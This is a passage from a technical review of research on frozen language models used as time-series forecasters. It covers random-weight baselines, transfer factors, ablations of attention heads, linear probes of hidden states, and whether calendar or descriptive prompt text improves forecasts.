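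Random weights are a strong baseline even for models pretrained on numerical series. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) froze seven such models, trained classifiers on their output vectors, and repeated the procedure with five randomly initialized copies of each. Across 183 model-dataset pairs, pretraining raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the pretrained model did better in 127 pairs, worse in 53 and the same in 3. The average gain was positive for all seven models, but after a correction for running seven tests, only NuTime's advantage was statistically significant.

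ROCKET, a classifier built on random filters that slide along the series, averaged 75.4% accuracy on 24 shared datasets, compared with 73.1% for the best pretrained model. This comparison favors ROCKET somewhat, because each pretrained model's figure is an average over four classifiers, not the score of the best one.

These results concern classification, in which a random network only has to keep different classes apart. Forecasting may be harder because it requires recovering numerical values from the same vectors. In Qiu and colleagues' forecasting system, using a frozen random GPT-2 gave a higher absolute error on every dataset than using no language model. Beating random weights is therefore a demanding test in some systems and a very weak one in others.

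### Choosing a control

Forecasting studies usually compare the pretrained model with a control that has random weights at the default scale. This shows only whether pretraining changed the weights in some useful way, which could be a pattern-matching skill or just a better scale. Other controls help distinguish between these explanations.

| Control | What an advantage over it indicates | Main weakness |
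|---|---|---|
| Frozen random weights | Pretraining improved the weights in some way | May scramble the input and be easy to beat |
| Near-identity weights | The layers do some useful processing | May still distort the input |
| Random weights with the pretrained spectrum | The weights connect useful directions, beyond being well scaled | Does not separate language from other training |
| Same network trained from scratch on forecasting data | Text is a better preparation than the forecasting data alone | Trains far more weights than input-output tuning |
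| Same network pretrained on other sequences | Language offers something those sequences do not | Amount and difficulty of training also differ |

The near-identity backbone of Zhang and colleagues, which has diagonal weight matrices, still changes its input, because attention adds a weighted average over positions to each vector. Setting the output matrices and constants of the attention and feed-forward parts to zero in every GPT-2 layer would give an exact identity, since each part adds its result to its input. Apart from the final normalization, that network is the same as one with the backbone removed, so the removal test already serves as an exact identity control.

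The spectrum describes how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. Any square weight matrix factors as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect vectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which are the stretching factors. To build the control, a researcher would keep $\Sigma$ and replace $U$ and $V$ with random matrices of the same kind. Each matrix would then stretch vectors exactly as much as before, but in random directions.

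Matching the standard deviation, as Lu and colleagues did, is a looser control. For weights that average about zero, it fixes only the sum of the squared singular values. In a random 768-by-768 matrix with GPT-2's default standard deviation of 0.02, that sum is about 236 and no singular value is much above 1.1. A trained matrix with the same standard deviation could put half of that sum into ten directions, each with a singular value of about 3.4, and would then treat its inputs very differently from the random one.

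Testing random weights with the full pretrained spectrum would help answer the question Kumavat and colleagues left open, whether training on text builds general machinery for processing sequences or only leaves the matrices better conditioned. If these weights forecast as well as the originals, conditioning would be enough to explain the benefit.

Testing whether language itself helps requires pretraining the same network on something else. Lu and colleagues did this with bit strings, but recalling bit strings is much simpler than predicting text. A better comparison would use synthetic sequences with nested and repeating patterns, and as much training as the language model received. Zhang and colleagues built a time-series version of GPT-2, which addresses the more practical question of whether numerical data would have been better to train on.

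### Faster learning or a lower final error

Language weights could make a forecaster learn faster, end with a lower error, or both. Riachi and colleagues measure the speed advantage as the training data saved. Let $\mathcal{L}_R^{-1}(\ell)$ be the number of training tokens that a model with a random start needs to reach a validation loss of $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}_P^{-1}(\ell)$ the number that a pretrained model needs. The saving is

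$$D_T(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_R^{-1}(\ell) - \mathcal{L}_P^{-1}(\ell)$$

If the random model never reaches $\ell$, as happened when they trained all of T5's weights, the first term does not exist and the saving is unlimited.

A poor learning rate could also stop a randomly initialized model from improving, so Riachi and colleagues tested several settings for the 220-million-parameter model with binned inputs. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, along with batch size, weight decay and warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. The model initialized with language weights had a lower loss than the randomly initialized one in most configurations. This makes a tuning error less likely, but the range of learning rates is far narrower than in Rothermel and colleagues' study. The main summary also averages over all settings, while a fair comparison would use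 the best setting for each initialization.

A persistent gap in loss does not necessarily imply a similar gap in forecast error. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* reports both measures for Qwen3-0.6B started from pretrained weights and from random weights, with training settings tuned separately for each method of binning the numbers. With 1,024 evenly spaced bins and values divided by their mean absolute value, the random start ended with a slightly lower loss (1.697 against 1.700) but a 9% higher forecast error (MASE).

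The next table gives the final MASE for all nine encodings, with the language start first and the random start second. "Mean" scaling divides a series by its average absolute value, and "standard" scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. "Dense center" spacing makes the bins narrower near the middle of the range.

| Scaling and bin spacing | 4,096 bins | 1,024 bins | 512 bins |
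|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, dense center | 2.554 / 2.853 | 2.519 / 2.473 | 2.813 / 2.606 |
| Mean, even | 2.473 / 2.705 | 3.147 / 3.440 | 4.868 / 5.226 |
| Standard, even | 2.594 / 2.639 | 2.389 / 2.481 | 2.342 / 2.557 |

Starting from language-trained weights gave lower error than starting from random weights in seven of nine cases, by 2% to 10%. Random weights gave lower error in the other two, by 2% and 7%. The paper's claim that pretrained models consistently achieve lower or comparable error is therefore overstated. The encoding mattered much more than the starting weights. With 512 evenly spaced bins, changing the scaling halved the error with either set of weights.

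Roger and colleagues used the same model and training data, but they report in their appendix that the two starting points lead to about the same error under every training method. In their main text, however, they say that language-pretrained models reach lower error.

Part of the conflict may be over how large a difference counts. Roger and colleagues use 1,024 evenly spaced bins with standard scaling. For that encoding, *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* found a final gap of 4%, which would be easy to miss in a plot of errors that fell steeply during training. The larger conflict remains with Riachi and colleagues, who used a different language model and different data, and ran each experiment with three random seeds, compared with one for Roger and colleagues.

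The evidence for faster learning is more consistent. Roger and colleagues also offer an explanation for it, based on whether different series pull the weights in the same direction. For 32 series with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_{32}$, they compute the average similarity between pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{32 \times 31}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

With language weights, this value was high from the first step, so an update that helped one series tended to help the others. With random weights, it stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of learned structure from that of the initial weights' statistics. Testing random weights with the pretrained spectrum would be a direct way to separate the two.

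### How to read the transfer factors

Roger and colleagues summarize the speed advantage as a single number, the transfer factor, for each training method. The table lists these factors with the CRPS after 128 steps (lower is better). Each pair gives the language start first and the random start second.

| Parts trained | CRPS, one step ahead | CRPS, 64 steps ahead | Transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|
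| Encoder and head | 59.6 / 111.6 | 141.5 / 141.3 | 2.3 |
| Encoder, head and LoRA on attention | 22.5 / 50.7 | 138.8 / 137.9 | 3.4 |
| LoRA on attention | 20.1 / 154.5 | 137.2 / 171.4 | 5.2 |
| Everything | 49.5 / 151.8 | 119.0 / 168.9 | 6.8 |

The appendix defines transfer as a difference in training data, using the same formula as Riachi and colleagues. But the figure with these numbers describes them as ratios of training steps, and a value like 2.3 only makes sense as a ratio. If a pretrained model reaches some level of error after 100 steps, a factor of 2.3 means that the random model needs 230. The difference is 130 steps, or 16,640 training windows at 128 per step. At an error level that takes the pretrained model 1,000 steps to reach, the same factor would mean a difference ten times as large.

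The factors also all use the same baseline, a randomly initialized network in which every weight is trained. The factor of 2.3 for input-output tuning therefore compares a frozen pretrained backbone with a fully trained random network, not with a frozen random one. After 128 steps, the frozen random network did better than the fully trained one, with a one-step CRPS of 111.6 against 151.8. The factor might be lower if measured against the frozen random network, at least early in training.

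### Random and pretrained backbones under input-output tuning

The first row of the table is the closest test of the approach this reference describes. For forecasts one step ahead, the frozen language weights had a CRPS 47% lower than the frozen random weights. At 64 steps, the two were level.

That tie is weak evidence about longer forecasts in general, because neither system could predict that far ahead yet. The average correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.015 with language weights and 0.036 with random ones, compared with 0.227 for Chronos-Bolt. Step 128 is also very early in training. Warm-up covers the first 3% of training, or 150 steps in an epoch of 5,000, so the learning rate had probably not reached its full value.

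The tie also holds only for CRPS. The pretrained system's mean absolute error at 64 steps was 19% lower (147.9 against 183.5), so its median forecasts were better. The random system matched its CRPS because the spread around its median was more useful.

Roger and colleagues report that the frozen random backbone had also caught up by step 4,096. If this result holds, a language model's weights give no lasting benefit under input-output tuning in this system, even though they nearly halve the one-step CRPS at the start. The claim is based on curves from one model and one random seed.

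In other comparisons of frozen models, however, pretrained weights did better than random ones. They kept their advantage in Rothermel and colleagues' four classification tasks after training was tuned, and they won nearly every forecasting comparison using CALF or Qiu and colleagues' system.

The input encoder may explain the difference. Roger and colleagues train a separate vector for each of 1,024 bins, and a similar freedom let Zhong and Andreas steer a random network in useful directions. The model Roger and colleagues use is also 1,024 values wide, the width at which those random networks solved every task. Qiu and colleagues instead build each patch vector from a small set of directions in the language model's vocabulary. This limits the possible patch vectors and may keep the encoder from finding the directions in which a random network would be useful.

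## What inside the frozen model is reused?

Researchers don't yet know what a forecaster reuses from a frozen language model. The model may contribute general skills with sequences, such as finding an earlier pattern and repeating what followed it, or its weights may transmit signals better than random ones do. Experiments on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, show that its hidden states can produce curves resembling real series, and that its periodic forecasts depend heavily on a few parts of the frozen layers. They don't show which of the model's abilities improve the forecasts.

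### Four explanations

| Explanation | What pretraining provides | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence operations | Attention heads that find a repeated pattern and copy what followed | The largest benefit when patterns recur at changing intervals |
| Suitable geometry | Hidden states that already vary as time series do | Simple trained maps can read forecasts from them |
| Good conditioning | Weights that transmit signals and gradients without distorting them much | Random weights with the same spectrum work as well |
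| Principal component analysis | Attention that keeps the main directions of variation | Replacing attention with this analysis costs little accuracy |

More than one explanation can be true. For example, an attention head that copies repeated patterns would also give the hidden states of a periodic series a periodic geometry.

### Copying from the window

Language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and the text now ends in "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned the same idea into a forecasting method that needs no training:

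1. Take the last few values of the window.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the same length that is closest to them.
3. Copy the values that followed that stretch, and repeat the copy if the horizon is longer.

If the closest match in the utility's data ended exactly 24 hours ago, parroting produces the seasonal naive forecast. Unlike the seasonal naive method, parroting doesn't require the length of the cycle as an input.

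On 135 simulated chaotic systems, with windows of 512 values, parroting had lower errors than six time-series foundation models, including Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. Parroting also had the lowest mean absolute error on measurements from electronic circuits (0.083, against 0.111 for Chronos), but Moirai and Time-MoE did better on a turbulent flow. Chronos often copies in the same way when it forecasts chaotic systems. But it beat parroting on short windows, so it must also use other methods, such as continuing a local trend.

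Chronos learned from numerical series, so its behavior doesn't show that a model trained on text also copies numbers. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that induction heads explain why language models can forecast, but they did not test this inside a language model. Their indirect evidence concerns window length. Parroting's error one step ahead falls with the length $L$ of the window as

$$e \propto L^{-1/d}$$

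where $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. With $d = 2$, a window four times as long halves the error. Earlier experiments had found that the errors of language models on such systems also follow a power law. But an older method, which fits a linear model to several similar past states, has a similar law, so the resemblance doesn't identify copying as the mechanism.

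Patches make copying harder when the cycle is not a whole number of patches long. A daily cycle takes exactly three eight-hour patches, so yesterday's patches line up with today's. With a 25-hour cycle, patches that start at the same point in the cycle are at least 200 hours apart. That is longer than the utility's 192-hour window, so an attention head would have no exact match to copy.

Qiu and colleagues found that the language model helped most on series that change over time. Copying could explain part of this, because an attention head that searches for a pattern can still find it when the timing of a cycle shifts. But plain copying also repeats outdated levels, so another mechanism would be needed when a series drifts.

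### Deleting parts of the frozen layers

Roger and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-0.6B that matter for periodic series, using the version with input-output tuning. They set the output of each of its 448 attention heads and 28 feed-forward layers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on 100 periodic windows and 80 windows of noise, constants, straight lines and random walks.

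| Deleted part | Rise in loss, periodic | Rise in loss, other |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer in layer 1 | 5.75 | 2.31 |
| Attention head 4 in layer 1 | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Both of these | 15.50 | 2.38 |
| Attention head 0 in layer 20 | 3.40 | 0.13 |
| All three | 18.55 | 3.69 |

Deleting both parts of layer 1 raised the loss on periodic series by 15.50, about 50% more than the sum of their separate effects (10.25). None of the other 27 pairs tested had a combined effect more than 20% above the sum. Roger and colleagues interpret the two parts of layer 1 as a circuit, a group of parts that work together.

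This test gives their most direct evidence that forecasts use particular frozen parts, but the evidence that those parts form a circuit is weaker. Setting an early layer's output to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, so removing both parts could do more damage than the sum of removing each separately, even if their functions were unrelated. Roger and colleagues also don't report which positions the head attends to, so it may not be copying anything. A frozen random network would be a useful comparison, since deleting parts of it might also damage its forecasts.

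They then deleted five components from the original language model, including the three in the table, and tested it on 2,000 Wikipedia passages. The average loss rose by 4.53, which makes the correct next token about 93 times less likely. The loss rose most on lists and passages with repeated sentence patterns, by 8 to 9, and by less than 2 on some dense, unrepetitive passages.

This result suggests that periodic series and repetitive text depend on some of the same parts. But Roger and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that some of the worst-affected passages have no obvious repeating pattern. Deleting any single attention head raised the loss on text by at most 0.04. They give no such figure for the feed-forward layer, which alone might account for most of the damage.

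### Turning ordinary text into curves

The geometric explanation is the one that Roger and colleagues favor. They tested it first with a linear probe. They passed 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the frozen model and joined the hidden states of all 28 layers into one vector $h_t$ of 28,672 numbers per token. The probe turns each vector into one value:

$$\hat{y}_t = w^{\top}h_t + b$$

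The probe turns each passage into a curve of 512 values, which is then standardized. No passage has a correct curve, so training compares each curve with 128 windows drawn from a bank of 10,000 real series, picks the closest window, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the curve closer to it. A penalty discourages the probe from producing the same kind of curve every time.

After training, the closest matches to the 1,920 curves included 686 different real series. Roger and colleagues report only 54 when the language model had random weights, and four when the pretrained model read random tokens instead of text. But their appendix averages the best 200 distinct matches for the random-weight model, and that would be impossible with only 54.

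The quality of the matches is more informative. The table gives the mean squared difference between the curves and the real series, using equal numbers of distinct matches.

| Distinct matches | Pretrained, text | Random weights, text | Pretrained, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.254 | 0.383 | 0.330 |
| 54 | 0.350 | 0.721 | – |
| 200 | 0.441 | 0.971 | – |

For two standardized curves with correlation $r$, the mean squared difference is $2(1-r)$. The best 200 matches therefore have a typical correlation of about 0.78 when the model's weights are pretrained and 0.51 when they are random. On 1,000 passages that the probe had not seen, the average difference was 0.72, a correlation of about 0.64, compared with 0.67 on the training passages, so the probe had not merely memorized its training text.

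These results show that the hidden states are compatible with time series, but not that a forecaster uses them that way. The probe reads text, and no numerical series passes through the language model. The probe's 28,672 weights were also trained to make the curves look like real series. Training the same probe to imitate artificial curves, such as random walks, would show whether the match is specific to real series.

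In a second test, Roger and colleagues checked whether the curves could be used for forecasting. They took the first 256 steps of 500 real series, found the most similar beginning among 10,000 text curves, and used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The mean squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last value. The text curve was more accurate in only 37% of cases, but its average error was lower because it did much better on series where the last value was a poor forecast, typically with a quarter of the error.

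Repeating the last value is also a weak baseline for this test. If the series and curves are standardized over all 512 steps, as in the probe experiment, two unrelated curves differ by about 2 on average, and a flat line at the series' mean has an error of about 1. An error of 1.91 would then be only slightly better than choosing a text curve at random. Roger and colleagues don't report results for a random text curve or a flat line at the mean.

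### The geometry of real inputs

The same group also passed a sine wave that repeats every 64 steps through the model and compared the distances between hidden states at the same point of the cycle with those between all pairs. In the pretrained model, states at the same point were relatively close from the start of training. In the random model, this structure appeared abruptly at around step 300. Yet in two-dimensional plots of the same kind of data, Roger and colleagues describe the pretrained model's states before training as unstructured. Two dimensions may capture too little of the variation to show a cycle present in the full space.

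They also measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If 50 directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 50. For series inputs it started at about 50 with language weights and 440 with random weights, then fell to about 27 and 10 during training. Language pretraining therefore gave the model a compact representation that the random network had to develop.

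However, the random network developed this geometry quickly. After training, the two models arranged their states for test waveforms in much the same way, with a similarity of 0.855 to 0.988 on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. If a network can learn a geometry from time series within a few hundred steps, starting with it may speed up training without lowering the final error. Under input-output tuning, though, a random backbone stays frozen, so a good starting geometry could matter more.

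With language weights, gradients from different series agree strongly from the first step. This agreement fits this account, but it also fits the conditioning account, because frozen layers that transmit gradients well could help the encoder learn even if they contained no useful patterns.

Roger and colleagues looked for features that time series and text share. They trained crosscoders on the original language model and a version fine-tuned for forecasting. A crosscoder is a network that describes the hidden states of two models using one set of features. One feature responded to sudden jumps in a series and to passages full of measurements. Another responded to isolated spikes and to accounts of naval battles with exact times. A third responded to missing data and to placeholders for unknown words.

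These examples are easy to overinterpret. Roger and colleagues selected the four features with the clearest links, and the idea that a spike and a naval battle match because both are sudden events is a human interpretation. The feature for jumps was active in 42% to 50% of all series windows, so it isn't very specific to jumps. Roger and colleagues also did not test whether switching the features off made forecasts worse.

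### Attention as principal component analysis

Zhou and colleagues propose another explanation for the success of *One Fits All*. They argue that trained attention behaves like principal component analysis (PCA), which would be useful for many kinds of data, including time series.

Their argument uses a simplified attention layer that replaces each input $x_i$ with a weighted average $\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$. The weights come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^{\top}Ax_j$, where $A$ combines the query and key matrices. They derive a bound on how strongly the layer's output responds to changes in its input. Making this response small requires a small value of

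$$\sum_i \Bigl|x_i - \sum_j P_{ij}x_j\Bigr|^2 \;\approx\; \sum_i \bigl|x_i - X^{\top}XAx_i\bigr|^2$$

The approximation assumes that $A$ is small and that the inputs, which form the rows of $X$, average zero. If $A$ has rank $m$, the right side is smallest when

$$A^{*} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\lambda_k}v_kv_k^{\top}$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $v_k$ are the largest eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X$ and their eigenvectors. Then $X^{\top}XA^{*} = \sum_k v_kv_k^{\top}$, which projects each input onto the top $m$ principal components.

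The algebra in this last step is correct, but the argument does not show that training leads to PCA. Zhou and colleagues say that training pushes the gradient to zero, but this is true of the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Their bound concerns the gradient of the layer's output with respect to its input. There is no reason to expect language training to make that gradient vanish, since a layer that ignored its input would be useless.

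The solution also conflicts with the assumption that $A$ is small. Approximating the softmax for $N$ positions produces a factor of $1/N$, which Zhou and colleagues drop. With that factor restored, the average score of a position with itself is $m$. If ten components are kept, a position with that average score would weight itself $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as heavily as a position with a score of zero. The approximation fails at much smaller scores. Real GPT-2 layers also transform the values they average and prevent each position from using later ones, but the simplified layer does neither.

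One experiment used the ETTh2 dataset to measure the cosine similarity between vectors at different positions. In a randomly initialized GPT-2, the average was 0.1 to 0.2 in every layer. With pretrained weights, it rose with depth and exceeded 0.9 in the last layer. Replacing attention with PCA left this pattern unchanged.

Vectors can be highly similar without PCA. For example, if each is the sum of a large shared vector and a smaller individual one, with squared lengths in a ratio of nine to one, their average similarity is about 0.9. If the pattern remains after attention is replaced, other parts of the network may be producing it. A better test would compare forecast errors before and after the replacement.

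Zhou and colleagues also found that the benefit was not unique to GPT-2. With 5% of the training data from ETTm2, the mean squared error was 0.308 with GPT-2, 0.318 with BERT (another language model) and 0.315 with BEiT (a model pretrained on images). This suggests that whatever transfers is not specific to language, but it is weak evidence that anything transferred from images, because PatchTST scored 0.314 without any pretraining.

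*Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024) proposes the related theory that attention projects queries onto the principal components of the keys in a transformed space, and that the value vectors learn the numbers needed to do so. Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, compared the actual value vectors with the predicted ones in ten vision transformers and found poor agreement. Even with the best possible pairing, the highest average cosine similarity was 0.32, and similarity was also low in language models. This shows that a plausible formula for attention may not describe trained models, though it does not refute the simpler claim of Zhou and colleagues.

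### Conditioning and weight spectra

Well-conditioned weights scale the different directions of a signal by similar amounts, so none is lost or dominates. Conditioning matters even when the backbone is frozen, because the encoder's gradients pass through it. Kumavat and colleagues overlook this when they argue that freezing rules out an optimization benefit. In their comparison, pretrained weights lowered the MASE from 0.401 to 0.386 on ETTh1, from 0.322 to 0.229 on ETTm1 and from 2.050 to 1.259 on Weather. Each score comes from one forecast, and the gains could come from better sequence operations or better conditioning.

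Zhou and colleagues report a much larger benefit from pretraining on ETTh1 with 10% of the training data, where the mean squared error is 0.427 with pretraining and 1.326 without. But 0.427 matches their result with all the data, and elsewhere they report 0.590 for the pretrained system with 10%. The gap is still large with 0.590, but it doesn't show what pretraining contributed.

Wolff and colleagues examined weight spectra in their demand forecasters, using a theory that well-trained weight matrices have a characteristic pattern of eigenvalues. For a weight matrix $W$, the theory expects the density of large eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^{\top}W$ to fall as a power law:

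$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

The input layer trained with Flan-T5 had a spectrum with a steeper tail than the one trained with GPT-2, and the Flan-T5 system forecast better. A linear output layer had an irregular spectrum. Replacing the linear layers with MLPs made the spectrum more regular and lowered the error.

These spectra belong to the trained encoder and output head, not to the frozen language model, so they can't show whether the language model's weights are well conditioned. It is also unclear how $\alpha$ relates to accuracy. Wolff and colleagues say in their main text that smaller values, close to 2, are better, but in their appendix that higher values go with higher accuracy. They use the spectra to diagnose forecasters and say they have not tried to identify what the language model transfers.

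### An experiment to separate copying from conditioning

A researcher could separate these explanations by removing a frozen model's ability to copy while keeping its conditioning almost unchanged. GPT-2 would suit the experiment, with four versions of the frozen backbone:

| Frozen backbone | Can it copy patterns? | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Yes | Original |
| Random directions with the pretrained spectrum | No | Similar |
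| Pretrained, copying heads disabled | Much less | Nearly unchanged |
| Pretrained, as many other heads disabled | Yes | Nearly unchanged |

To find the copying heads, the researcher would give GPT-2 a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and see which heads attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Replacing a head's output with its average, instead of zero, would disrupt later layers less. The random version should preserve the spectrum of the product of each head's query and key matrices, because attention scores depend on that product. It should also preserve the spectrum of the product of the value and output matrices.

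Each backbone would get a new linear encoder, applied to one patch at a time, and a linear head, applied only to the last position, so any copying from earlier patches would have to happen in the frozen attention. A more flexible encoder might make a random network look better than it is. Zhong and Andreas found that wide random networks can learn a lookup task when their input embeddings are trained.

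The test data would contain two kinds of synthetic series. In one, every window repeats a new random pattern. The pattern's length is always a whole number of patches but varies between windows, so the trained parts could not learn a fixed distance to copy from. In the other, the last patch contains everything needed for the forecast. The researcher would tune the learning rate separately for each backbone and repeat every run with several random seeds.

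If conditioning explains the benefit, the random backbone with the pretrained spectrum should match the original on both kinds of series. If copying explains it, that backbone and the one with its copying heads disabled should do worse on repeated patterns, while all four should do about equally well on series where the last patch is enough. If the random backbone does worse but disabling the copying heads makes no difference, GPT-2 must be using some other operation that it learned from text.

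## Does the model make use of text supplied with the numbers?

A large frozen model can use text that adds information the numbers lack, but most reported gains from prompts don't show that it does. The best evidence that it can comes from *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting* (Michaelsson and Nguyen, 2026). A frozen seven-billion-parameter model forecast bike rentals better when its prompt gave the dates of each window, and most of the gain disappeared when the prompt gave dates from other windows instead. On tasks that depend on a written warning or notice, *Time-LLM* does far worse than a large language model prompted directly.

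### Three kinds of text

The utility could put several kinds of text before its load readings. One is a fixed description, such as "hourly electricity load, forecast the next 48 hours". A model trained on many datasets can use this description to identify which one a window comes from. Because the description is the same for every window, it contains no information about why one Tuesday's load differs from the next.

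Window statistics, such as the minimum, maximum and median, come from the readings. They can still give the model information, because normalizing each window removes the load's level and spread before the encoder receives it.

Outside information, such as a notice that a factory will close on Tuesday, is not in the readings. A language model should have its greatest advantage with this kind of information, since an ordinary numerical forecaster cannot take a notice as input. Calendar dates are a borderline case because they are also outside information, but a developer can easily supply them as numbers.

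### How text and patches share a sequence

The system looks up the prompt's tokens in the language model's embedding table and places the resulting vectors before the patch vectors. A 120-token prompt followed by 24 patches makes a sequence of 144 positions.

The text has to come before the patches because no position can use information from later ones. If the text came last, the outputs at the patch positions would be the same as without it, so it could not affect the forecast in a model such as *Time-LLM*, whose head uses only those outputs.

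In each attention head, the output for patch $i$ is a blend of two averages:

$$o_i = s_i\,a_i^{\text{text}} + (1-s_i)\,a_i^{\text{patches}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of attention on the text, and the two $a_i$ terms are the weighted averages over the text positions and the patch positions. The text cannot attend to the patches, so a fixed prompt supplies the same keys and values for every window. The prompt therefore works like a constant extra component in each layer, which the encoder can learn to use regardless of what the words mean. PaP-NF puts trained vectors, rather than text, before its patches, and they work the same way.

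A gain from adding a prompt therefore does not show that the model uses the prompt's meaning. If the model does use the meaning, replacing the prompt with wrong text of the same length should remove the gain. Jin and colleagues report that *Time-LLM*'s error rises by more than 8% without its prompt, but removing the prompt does not test whether its meaning matters. Michaelsson and Nguyen describe a study by Niu and colleagues in which random text and random vectors worked as well as the real prompt in a GPT-2 system based on *One Fits All*. However, the real prompts were fixed descriptions, so they contained little useful information.

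### Calendar text for bike rentals

Michaelsson and Nguyen tested text that changes with each window. Their system follows *Time-LLM*, with 1,000 text prototypes and a fully frozen backbone, either Qwen2.5-0.5B or Qwen2.5-7B. It forecasts 48 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the previous 96 hours. The data cover 2011 and 2012, with 12,180 windows for training and 3,481 for testing.

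They trained each backbone with four prompts:

- no text
- a fixed description of the dataset, its daily, weekly and seasonal patterns, and the task
- the same description plus calendar text, which gives the start and end of the history and the forecast, and the number of hours that fall on each weekday
- the description plus calendar text shuffled between windows, so that a Monday morning might come with the text for a Saturday evening

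The prompt vectors stay frozen, so for a given backbone all four versions train the same weights. The table gives the mean squared error on the test set. PatchTST, which received no calendar information, had an error of 0.381.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| Fixed description | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| Calendar text | 0.366 | 0.356 |
| Shuffled calendar text | 0.379 | 0.424 |

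Calendar text cut the larger model's error by 18%, while shuffled text cut it by 2%. The difference was significant (p < 0.001), even after a correction for overlapping test windows. The larger model therefore passes the wrong-text test and must have used the content of the calendar text. For the smaller model, correct text was 3% better than shuffled text, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The fixed description made no significant difference with either model.

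The 18% gain overstates the practical value of the text, because the larger model was unusually poor without it. With calendar text, the larger model's error was only 4% lower than the smaller model's error without text. Michaelsson and Nguyen suggest that useful inputs are harder to find through training in the larger model because its vectors are wider. They also used the same learning rate for every version, which may have suited the smaller model better, and they ran each version with only one random seed.

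The short look-back window probably made the calendar text more useful too. About one window in seven contains no weekend hours, so its readings give little indication of whether Saturday begins tomorrow or the day after. A full-week window would always include a weekend. Calendar text raised the larger model's training time from 3 to 32 minutes per pass through the data and its peak memory from 38 to 71 GB. Supplying the weekday as a number would add almost nothing to either. The thesis includes no version with numerical calendar inputs, so it shows that a frozen model can use dates written as text, but not that text is a good way to supply them.

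### Does the model know about holidays?

Michaelsson and Nguyen also found that, with calendar text, the larger model's error was 18% lower than PatchTST's on windows that included one of seven special dates in the test period (p = 0.043) and 4% lower on the other windows (p = 0.384). They suggest that the language model learned about holidays from its training on text, since the prompt gives the date but never names the holiday.

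The results for individual dates also fit a simpler explanation. The training data include the second half of 2011, so the system could have learned that demand is unusual on a particular date.

| Date in 2012 | Error relative to PatchTST | Same date in 2011? |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | −59% | Yes |
| Christmas Eve | −45% | Yes |
| Christmas Day | −42% | Yes |
| Labor Day, September 3 | −26% | No |
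| Thanksgiving, November 22 | −1% | No |
| Veterans Day (observed), November 12 | +9% | No |
| Columbus Day, October 8 | +21% | No |

The three largest gains are on the three dates that did not move between the years. Knowledge of holidays should also help with Thanksgiving, but the gain there was negligible. However, a remembered date cannot explain the gain on Labor Day, because that holiday moved. The table covers only seven dates, and the windows for Christmas Eve and Christmas Day largely overlap. The comparison with PatchTST also mixes the effect of the text with differences between the two forecasters. Comparing correct with shuffled text on these dates would isolate that effect.

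In a separate test on mobile-network data, the same system, given calendar text, roughly matched PatchTST (0.679 against 0.676). Michaelsson and Nguyen did not vary the prompt in that test, so the result does not show whether the model used the text.

### Descriptions and window statistics

Qiu and colleagues report larger gains from their prompt, which combines a fixed description with window statistics. The table shows their frozen system's average mean squared error with and without the prompt.

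| Backbone | Familiar data, with | Without | Unseen data, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.471 | 0.488 | 0.524 | 0.673 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.541 | 0.726 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.477 | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.679 |

Removing the prompt raised the error by 2% to 5% on familiar datasets and by 28% to 34% on unseen ones. On unseen data, it also reduced the share of patches that the router sent through GPT-2 from 73% to 38%.

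These results do not show that the models use the prompt's content, because Qiu and colleagues did not test the models with wrong text. The researchers also do not say whether they retrained the systems without prompts. If they only deleted the prompt at test time, the frozen layers received a kind of sequence that did not occur while the other parts were being trained, and that alone could have raised the error.

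If the prompt does convey information, it is more likely to come from the statistics than from the descriptions. Each description covers a whole dataset, while the system forecasts each variable separately. For example, the ETTh1 prompt mentions an oil temperature and six power loads but does not identify which of the seven the model is forecasting. The minimum, maximum and median differ between variables, and they restore some of the information that normalization removes. Swapping the statistics between windows and, separately, the descriptions between datasets would show whether the model uses either.

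### Tasks that require the text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 71 tasks in which good forecasts depend on the text. The tasks come from seven fields, including energy, transport and retail. The researchers wrote the text by hand and sometimes edited the series to match it. In one task, the text gives upper and lower limits for the future values. In another, it explains that the series shows solar power, which falls to zero at night.

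Their score extends CRPS, the measure of a whole forecast distribution:

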